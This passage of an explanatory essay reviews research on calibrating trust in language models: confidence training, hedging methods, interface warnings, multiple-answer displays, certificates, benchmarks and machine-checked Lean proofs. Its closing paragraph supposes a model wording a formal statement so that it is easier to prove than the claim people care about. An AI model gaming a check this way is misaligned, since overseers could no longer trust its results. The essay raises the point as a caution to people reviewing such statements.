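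Most of the benefit came from the reward. When the researchers told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the Brier-trained model to skip the analysis, its error was still only 0.09, and it wrote less than half as much text.

Suppose a model gives a user 100 answers, 62 of them right, and the user gains 1 point by acting on a right answer and loses 3 by acting on a wrong one. Acting on every answer would score 62 − 38 × 3 = −52. Now suppose the model states 80% confidence for 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 44% for the other 50, of which 22 are right. This invented split is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.69, like the trained model's. Acting only on the more confident answers would score 40 − 10 × 3 = 10, so the user benefits from a model that would not be worth following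 without the stated confidence.

On unfamiliar questions, the AUC barely fell, but the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Stated confidence still helped identify the more doubtful answers, but the percentages were often wrong. If only 30 of the 50 answers with 80% confidence were right, acting on them would return 30 − 20 × 3 = −30. A user can correct for overconfidence if someone has measured it, but probably nobody has for a subject that is new to the model.

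Training on mathematics problems carried over less well to other subjects. It cut the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, but on other subjects the calibration error was 0.25 and the AUC only 0.60. When the researchers first showed the model examples of how to analyse uncertainty, its calibration on other subjects improved further, but its accuracy on them fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. On unfamiliar tasks, the model trained on the paragraph questions sometimes gave contradictory answers in different attempts, with confidence levels that added up to more than 100%.

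This was a small model, and larger ones may respond differently. But a model doesn't have to be good at a subject to identify the questions it can't answer. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a model that can't read the language can simply say so, while one that can read a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

Developers can't count on more capable models to be well calibrated. In the finance test from September 2026, Fable 5's stated confidence was informative, while GPT-5.6-sol's hardly varied.

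### Training a model to hedge

Most people see a model's confidence expressed in words rather than percentages, and a model that has learned to state accurate percentages may not use "probably" any more carefully. Methods for matching a model's wording to its chance of being right are called linguistic calibration. A related approach matches the wording to how consistently the model gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is true.

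Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, took the second approach. For each of 5,654 training questions, they collected ten answers from a model and calculated what share of the other answers did not contradict each one. They then chose a hedge to match that share, using research on how people interpret such phrases:

| Share of answers that don't contradict it | Hedge |
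|---|---|
| 20–30% | Unlikely |
| 40–55% | Possible |
| 55–70% | Likely |
| 80–90% | Very likely |
| Over 90% | Certain |

The researchers had another model add the hedges to the answers, then trained the original model on these edited answers. The trained model can hedge without generating ten answers each time, whereas methods such as semantic entropy need several answers to each question.

Eikema and colleagues measured how well the hedges matched the model's consistency, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. A model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when told to express uncertainty and 0.78 after training. It scored nearly as well on two other sets of trivia questions (0.76 and 0.77), which differed substantially from the training questions in style and difficulty. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

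Like semantic entropy, this training does not help with errors that a model repeats every time, so the model will still label those wrong answers "certain".

This training can also produce odd answers. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have done so. This accurately reflected how rarely the model gave his name, but a reader might take it as evidence against Elsley. The model had failed to find a good answer, so "I don't know" would have been clearer.

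### Rewriting the hedges afterwards

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong et al., 2026) describes a way to rewrite a model's answers without changing the model. The researchers first built a dictionary of hedging phrases, from "my random guess is" to "without a doubt". For each phrase, a language model wrote 20 sentences using it, such as a version of "The restaurant serves delicious food". Three other models each rated every sentence three times for how confident it sounded, from 0 to 100. The dictionary records each phrase's typical rating and how much its ratings vary, because a phrase is less useful if readers interpret it differently.

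The system then handles a new answer in three steps:

1. It estimates the model's confidence from the answer's wording, from the probabilities of its words, or from how many of 20 answers to the same question agree.
2. It corrects the estimate with a formula fitted to questions whose right answers are known.
3. It finds the five phrases in the dictionary that best match the corrected confidence, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

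The correction in the second step, known as Platt scaling, works on the logarithm of the odds:

ln(q′ / (1 − q′)) = w · ln(q / (1 − q)) + b

Here q is the original estimate, q′ is the corrected one, and w and b are the two numbers the system fits. If w were 0.5 and b were −0.5, for example, an estimate of 90% would become about 65%, and 60% would become about 43%. The correction lowers inflated confidence, but as long as w is positive, it leaves the answers in the same order, so it can't be used to tell that one answer is more doubtful than another if the original estimates didn't already show it.

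This may be why the choice of estimate mattered. Agreement among 20 answers gave the best results overall, probably because it adds information that the original wording lacked, but generating that many answers takes a lot of compute.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open models and three sets of questions. With agreement as the estimate, the method reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on average when they fitted the correction on questions from the same set, and by 30% to 62% when they fitted it on one set and used it on another. So the method still helped when the subject changed, although sometimes less. It also did better than telling the models to hedge or giving the rewriting model a target probability without the dictionary.

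Unlike the training by Eikema and colleagues, the correction depends on known answers, so it can allow for some consistent errors. If unanimous answers in some subject are right only 70% of the time, the system can learn to describe them as 70% likely, but it can't identify which of them are wrong.

The main weakness of these results is that the readers were language models. The same three models rated the dictionary's phrases and judged the rewritten answers, so the method may have learned to suit those particular models. Their ratings agreed well with people's, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But the researchers had given the models some human ratings as a guide, from the same work as the ratings used for this check, which may have inflated the agreement.

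### Would people understand it, want it and decide better?

Even if a model used "likely" consistently, readers might not interpret it consistently. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. A model that says "likely" whenever it is 60% sure may therefore convey more than 60% for a cold and less than 60% for a rare disease. A dictionary that gives each phrase a single probability does not allow for this, but a system could do so by choosing different words for different subjects.

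Stating confidence as a number avoids some of this confusion but creates other problems. People tend to read multiples of five as approximate and other numbers as precise, so a model that states 83% may seem to have made a more exact estimate than it has. People who are uncomfortable with numbers may also misread percentages. A rounded number next to a plain phrase, such as "probably, about 70%", might be easier to understand than either alone.

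People may not always prefer a well-calibrated model. Students in Price and Stone's experiments preferred the overconfident financial adviser, and a model that declines half of the hard questions may seem less useful than one that answers them all. If raters mark down hedged answers, preference training could undo some of the calibration. But people were harsher on confident advisers when they learned that the advice was wrong, and many followed a forecast more readily when it came with a sensible range. Users may therefore come to prefer honest uncertainty if they can see how answers turn out, but they have less reason to if they never find out.

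Automatic scores can't show whether calibrated models lead to better decisions. Damani, Eikema, Yeh and their colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy or consistency, not how people used it. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording to the model's internal confidence helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but did not make their own answers more accurate.

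A warning helps mainly people who can look the answer up, so a trial would need to let participants check answers with a realistic amount of effort. It would need to measure both the time they spent and the mistakes they avoided, because a model could prevent mistakes just by sounding so doubtful that people checked everything.

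## Interfaces, outside checks and teaching users

A company can change what users see around a model's answers without changing the model. Outsiders can test the model, and users can learn to look for different cues. Like the old cues, a new one may not predict accuracy, or people may not respond to it sensibly.

### Two tests for a trust cue

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) presents MATCH, a framework that traces how a property of an AI model, such as its accuracy, reaches the user. Users never observe the property directly. They see cues in the interface, which trigger rules of thumb, such as the assumption that a system that can explain itself must be capable.

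Liao and Sundar call a cue "warranted" if it meets three conditions. The developer must use it truthfully. It must be relevant, meaning it reflects a real property of the system. And it must lead to trust that matches that property, a condition they call calibration. Here the word refers to the user's trust, not the model's stated confidence. Researchers can test for calibration by making the system better or worse and checking whether users' trust rises or falls accordingly.

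In lens model terms, relevance concerns a cue's validity and calibration concerns how people use it. An attractive page design fails the relevance test, while an accuracy figure that few users understand may pass it but fail the calibration test.

MATCH deals with trust in a whole system, but both tests also apply to single answers. A relevant cue appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, or less often if it is a warning. People use it well if it widens the gap between the rates at which they accept right and wrong answers. A design that lowers both rates equally makes people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

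### Marking doubtful passages

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), the preprint of a study by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), found that highlighting low-probability measurements helped people. In one experiment, 120 people used a search tool based on GPT-3 to find out which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. For some of them, the tool showed a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less.

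In two routine comparisons, where the tool was mostly right, people did about equally well with and without highlighting. In a third, where the tool's first answer was often wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who also saw green marks on the more certain figures.

The highlighting worked by prompting people to search again. Among people who saw highlighting and whose first query covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question in the third comparison, compared with 5 of 24 in the second. Without highlighting, only 2 of 19 did so in either comparison. People therefore responded to the highlighting selectively, as the calibration test requires.

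However, the researchers made the cue relevant by giving the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third comparison. Red marks therefore fell mostly on real errors, and anyone who asked again could get the right figures. Outside the experiment, a model may give a wrong figure with high confidence and repeat it when asked again.

Highlighting did less well in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). About 400 people answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. The researchers made half the advice wrong. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

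| Form of the advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.2 |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.4 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 1.5 |
| Disclaimer added | 71% | 44% | 1.6 |

Highlighting cut acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14, though the second drop could be due to chance. If both drops are real, the gain and loss cancel out when 56% of the advice is right (14 × 0.56 ≈ 18 × 0.44). With a model that is right more often than that, people would make worse decisions with highlighting than without it.

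The two studies probably got different results because their marks meant different things. Spatharioti and colleagues marked only measurements, so a low probability suggested that the number might be wrong. Bo and colleagues marked any low-probability word, but a word's probability can be low just because several other words would fit as well. Readers can't tell from such a mark whether the fact is uncertain or only the wording.

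### Showing several answers

An interface can also generate several answers to the same question and show them together, so users don't have to ask again. In *One vs. Many*, Lee and colleagues (2024) had 252 people answer a factual question, then read one, two or three AI-written passages about it. The table shows how many people switched answers when their own differed from all or most of the passages.

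| Passages | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three split two to one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

Nearly everyone adopted an answer that the passages agreed on, right or wrong. When the passages disagreed, about 70% still followed the majority, and they did so about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Some people chose the passage that seemed "more logical" or "fluent", so they still relied on the old cues even when they had the new one.

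Showing several answers could still help across many questions, because disagreement is more common when a model is wrong. Suppose the answers agree on 80% of the questions the model gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. If people accept the model's answer 95% of the time when the answers agree and 70% of the time when they differ, they will accept 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. This is a modest improvement over accepting 95% of both, and it doesn't help with errors that the model repeats every time.

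*More Isn't Always Better* reports a similar result for panels of separate advisers. In this 2026 study, 348 people in Japan made 50 predictions each, such as whether someone's income was above $50,000. Their advisers were simple prediction programs, each 70% accurate, with explanations written by GPT-4o. With three advisers, people whose first income prediction was wrong adopted right advice 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46% when it was split. But people whose first prediction was right also adopted wrong advice 79% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 40% when it was split.

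Even so, people with three advisers predicted income more accurately than people with one (73.7% against 70.6%). The researchers had chosen programs that made different mistakes, so agreement among them was evidence that they were right. Having five advisers didn't improve accuracy further, perhaps because people gained nothing when the advisers split three to two. Answers from one language model share more of their mistakes than these programs did, so showing several would probably help less.

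### Answering before seeing the advice

Some designs make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Researchers call these and similar obstacles cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever answer the model gives. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which such designs reduced uncritical acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

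People who answer a question before seeing advice can compare the two. As with judging an adviser without feedback, the comparison is informative only if their own answer is better than a guess. Participants in the logic test were right only 36% of the time on their own, so when they disagreed with GPT-4o, they had little basis for knowing which of them was wrong. All of them answered first, yet those who saw plain advice still accepted 56% of the wrong advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show how much worse they would have done without answering first.

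The version with an implied answer tests forcing better, because people had to work out what GPT-4o was recommending. In a second task, they estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, and the advice left out the final calculation. The share who moved towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. Many apparently skipped the calculation and kept their own estimate, so leaving it out discouraged people from using good advice nearly as much as bad.

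*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot has little reason to adopt these designs, except perhaps where a mistake would be very serious.

### Warnings

In the logic test, a disclaimer with a reminder to verify the information improved people's judgment more clearly than the other designs did. The same disclaimer appeared under both right and wrong advice, so its likelihood ratio was exactly 1. If the effect is real, the disclaimer must have led people to read the argument more carefully. But the test used only two questions, and the disclaimer had no clear benefit in the jar task. Bo and colleagues also point out that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every time.

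A more detailed warning might work better. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, a preregistered experiment with 500 American adults. Of these, 116 saw only the usual warning that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 read a series of cards describing particular risks, each with an example conversation. Some cards dealt specifically with health, and some participants also read why language models make such errors. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

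The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. They didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a model. Confidence averaged 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Health-specific cards lowered trust further, but explaining how the errors arise had no clear effect.

Greater confidence wouldn't necessarily have been a good result, because among people who hadn't read the cards, those who understood language models less were more confident about when to rely on them. The experiment measured attitudes and didn't test whether people accepted fewer wrong answers or more right ones. Everyone also saw the same conversations, so it couldn't show whether trust would have fallen less for a more accurate model, as the calibration test requires.

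The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help with an impairment, but not for company when lonely. If a warning lowers trust most where a model is least accurate, it can help people choose which tasks to give the model. It will keep helping only if someone rewrites it when the model changes.

### Tests, certificates and published error rates

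Highlights, hedges and explanations come from the model or from the company that sells it. Training can add reassuring signs to wrong answers as easily as to right ones. A model can't set its own score on an outside test, so training can raise that score only by making more answers right or by exploiting a weakness in the test.

For a similar reason, Liao and Sundar recommend that the industry favour "expensive" cues, which take developers time and money to produce, such as thorough documentation, a record of audits, or certification by an established board. These are harder to use deceptively, though Liao and Sundar acknowledge that the expense could shut out smaller companies. But expense alone isn't enough. As with job applications, a signal works only if it is harder for the worse candidate to produce, and an elaborate chart is no harder to produce for the maker of a bad model than for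 the maker of a good one. A hard test does separate them, because the maker of the bad model would have to improve the model to pass.

People seem to care about outside involvement. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues interviewed 65 people about a "virtual doctor" based on a language model. Some didn't trust it at all, some trusted it completely, and many trusted it on certain conditions. Whether third parties helped develop and test the system was crucial to these judgments. Interviews can show which cues people say they use, but not whether systems tested by third parties are more accurate.

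Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certification raised people's trust in a system before they used it and made them less vigilant. Relying on a certificate this way is reasonable if the certifier rejects bad systems. A certificate that every applicant receives has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives no evidence that a system is good. The public can't easily tell a strict certifier from a lenient one unless the certifier publishes its rejections.

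Error rates for particular tasks, such as answering tax questions, would be more useful to most people than a pass or a single overall score. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines. Any two of the leading models gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions, and even models with nearly identical scores disagreed substantially. Models with similar overall scores can therefore have different strengths.

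Designers must also judge how much trust a chatbot deserves. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates how much its user trusts it and how much trust it deserves, then intervenes when the two diverge. After fifteen trial sessions, they concluded that their estimate of deserved trust should have started from evidence about the task instead of a general benchmark.

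Users can't rely on developers to publish such figures. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that only 17.4% of model information sheets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had the section on bias, risks and limitations filled in. Independent testers can provide some of the missing figures, as the nonprofit that tested election answers did. Users need these base rates to decide whether an unchecked answer is good enough for the stakes, but like a certificate, the rates don't show which answers are wrong.

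### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, an outside check can sometimes settle whether a particular answer is right. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, each step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if one fails, however elegant the writing or confident the tone.

Suppose a language model writes a 20-million-line proof in Lean. Reading it at one line per second without sleep would take more than seven months. Mathematicians could accept it without reading it all, because they can run Lean's proof checker, and others can repeat the check with separate programs.

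This cue passes both of Liao and Sundar's tests about as well as any cue could. A false proof has almost no chance of passing the check, and mathematicians would reject the result if the check failed. People who know no mathematics have to take someone's word that the check took place, but anyone with the file and a computer can repeat the check, so someone would soon expose a false report.

The check tests only whether the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that this statement means the same as the claim they care about, and that nobody has added an assumption. A flawless proof of a slightly different claim would also pass. But the statement is usually much shorter than a long proof, so experts can examine it closely. Checking the proof with several programs reduces the risk that a fault in one of them lets an error through.

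Nor is a valid proof much evidence about the same model's answers on other subjects, such as how to vote.

Few everyday questions allow a check like this. Nobody can deduce from axioms whether two drugs are safe together or when a town's voter registration closes, because the answers depend on facts about the world. Programs come closer because users can run them, but a few tests cover only some of the cases. Many users can at most have a machine check part of an answer, such as the arithmetic in a loan comparison, and find another source for the interest rates.

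### Teaching people what to look for

People can learn to read a familiar cue differently. The participants who came to distrust easy-to-read statements learned to do so from examples they already knew to be true or false. A course on AI could supply such examples, but many explain how the technology works, which may not help people spot wrong answers.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a course in which people played the part of a language model in training. They scored 55.2 on a test of AI literacy, against 51.4 for a control group, with the largest difference in understanding data. The two groups scored about the same (5.53 and 5.42) on the question about recognising when an AI is trying to persuade, so the course did not clearly improve that skill.

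Trials that measure what people do with a model's answers have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a course improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 study in which a short course didn't reduce students' reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. The two results are compatible, because students can ask better questions and still accept a wrong answer they can't check.

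Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, criticise the evidence for training educators because it comes mostly from interviews, knowledge tests and self-reports. They followed 87 people in higher education who took an online course and built 214 chatbots, and analysed more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half. The educators' tests of their chatbots didn't match how people later used them. This matters for anyone who learns to judge a model by trying it out, because a model can pass every test its owner thinks of and then be asked different questions.

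The way a model helps may also affect what people learn. MIT School of Architecture and Planning's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a one-month study of people judging news items with an AI's help. People were later better at spotting false news on their own if the AI had asked them guiding questions, although the questions slowed them down at the time. The study used only about 50 news items, and it tested people's judgment of news, not of the AI.

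Lessons about a particular model's habits can go out of date quickly. For example, watching for a model to back down could have helped with GPT-4.5 but not with GPT-5. Practices that don't depend on a model's style should last longer. These include opening the cited source, asking a question without revealing the answer one hopes for, and checking a few answers at random. To check this, researchers would have to switch models between the lesson and the test, then measure how often people accept right and wrong answers from the new one.

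Trained users also still need feedback, and checking still takes them time and effort. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that people have limited time and attention, and may accept a model's output unchecked when a task demands more than they have. A nurse who has taken an excellent course may still be too busy to open the source.

### What happens when developers optimise for a cue

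Developers have a reason to produce more of the cues that raise trust and fewer of those that lower it. They may drop marks on doubtful passages because users don't much like them. In the logic and jar experiment, people found GPT-4o's advice less helpful when any of the three designs was added, and highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate.

Suppose an interface marks 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A right answer is then 2.25 times as likely as a wrong one to be unmarked (90% divided by 40%), so the absence of a mark is useful reassurance. If the company removes three-quarters of the marks at random to please users, only 15% of wrong answers and 2.5% of right ones keep them. A mark is still as strong a warning as before, but the ratio for unmarked answers falls to 1.15. Users who had learned to relax when they saw no marks would miss more errors, and they couldn't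 tell from the screen that marks had been removed.

Agreement between sampled answers could become a weaker sign of accuracy if developers reward models for consistency, because that reward increases agreement whether or not the answers improve. Calibrated wording is safer while developers train it against known answers, but later preference training could undo the calibration if raters prefer confident prose.

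Outside tests can become less reliable too. If the questions become public, a developer can train a model on them, which will raise its score by more than its accuracy on new questions. Testers can guard against this by writing new questions for each test and keeping them secret until it is over. That costs money, and if the developer pays, the tester has some reason to be lenient. Publishing error rates for some tasks may also lead developers to improve performance on those tasks and neglect others. The published rates would then be accurate but a poor guide to performance on tasks the testers left out.

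A proof checker is the hardest of these checks to exploit, because the usual way to get a proof past it is to write a valid one. Optimising for that check therefore mostly produces more valid proofs. The remaining weak point is the formal statement being proved, which a model could word so that it is easier to prove than the claim people care about. As models write more of these statements, people will need to read them more carefully than the proofs.
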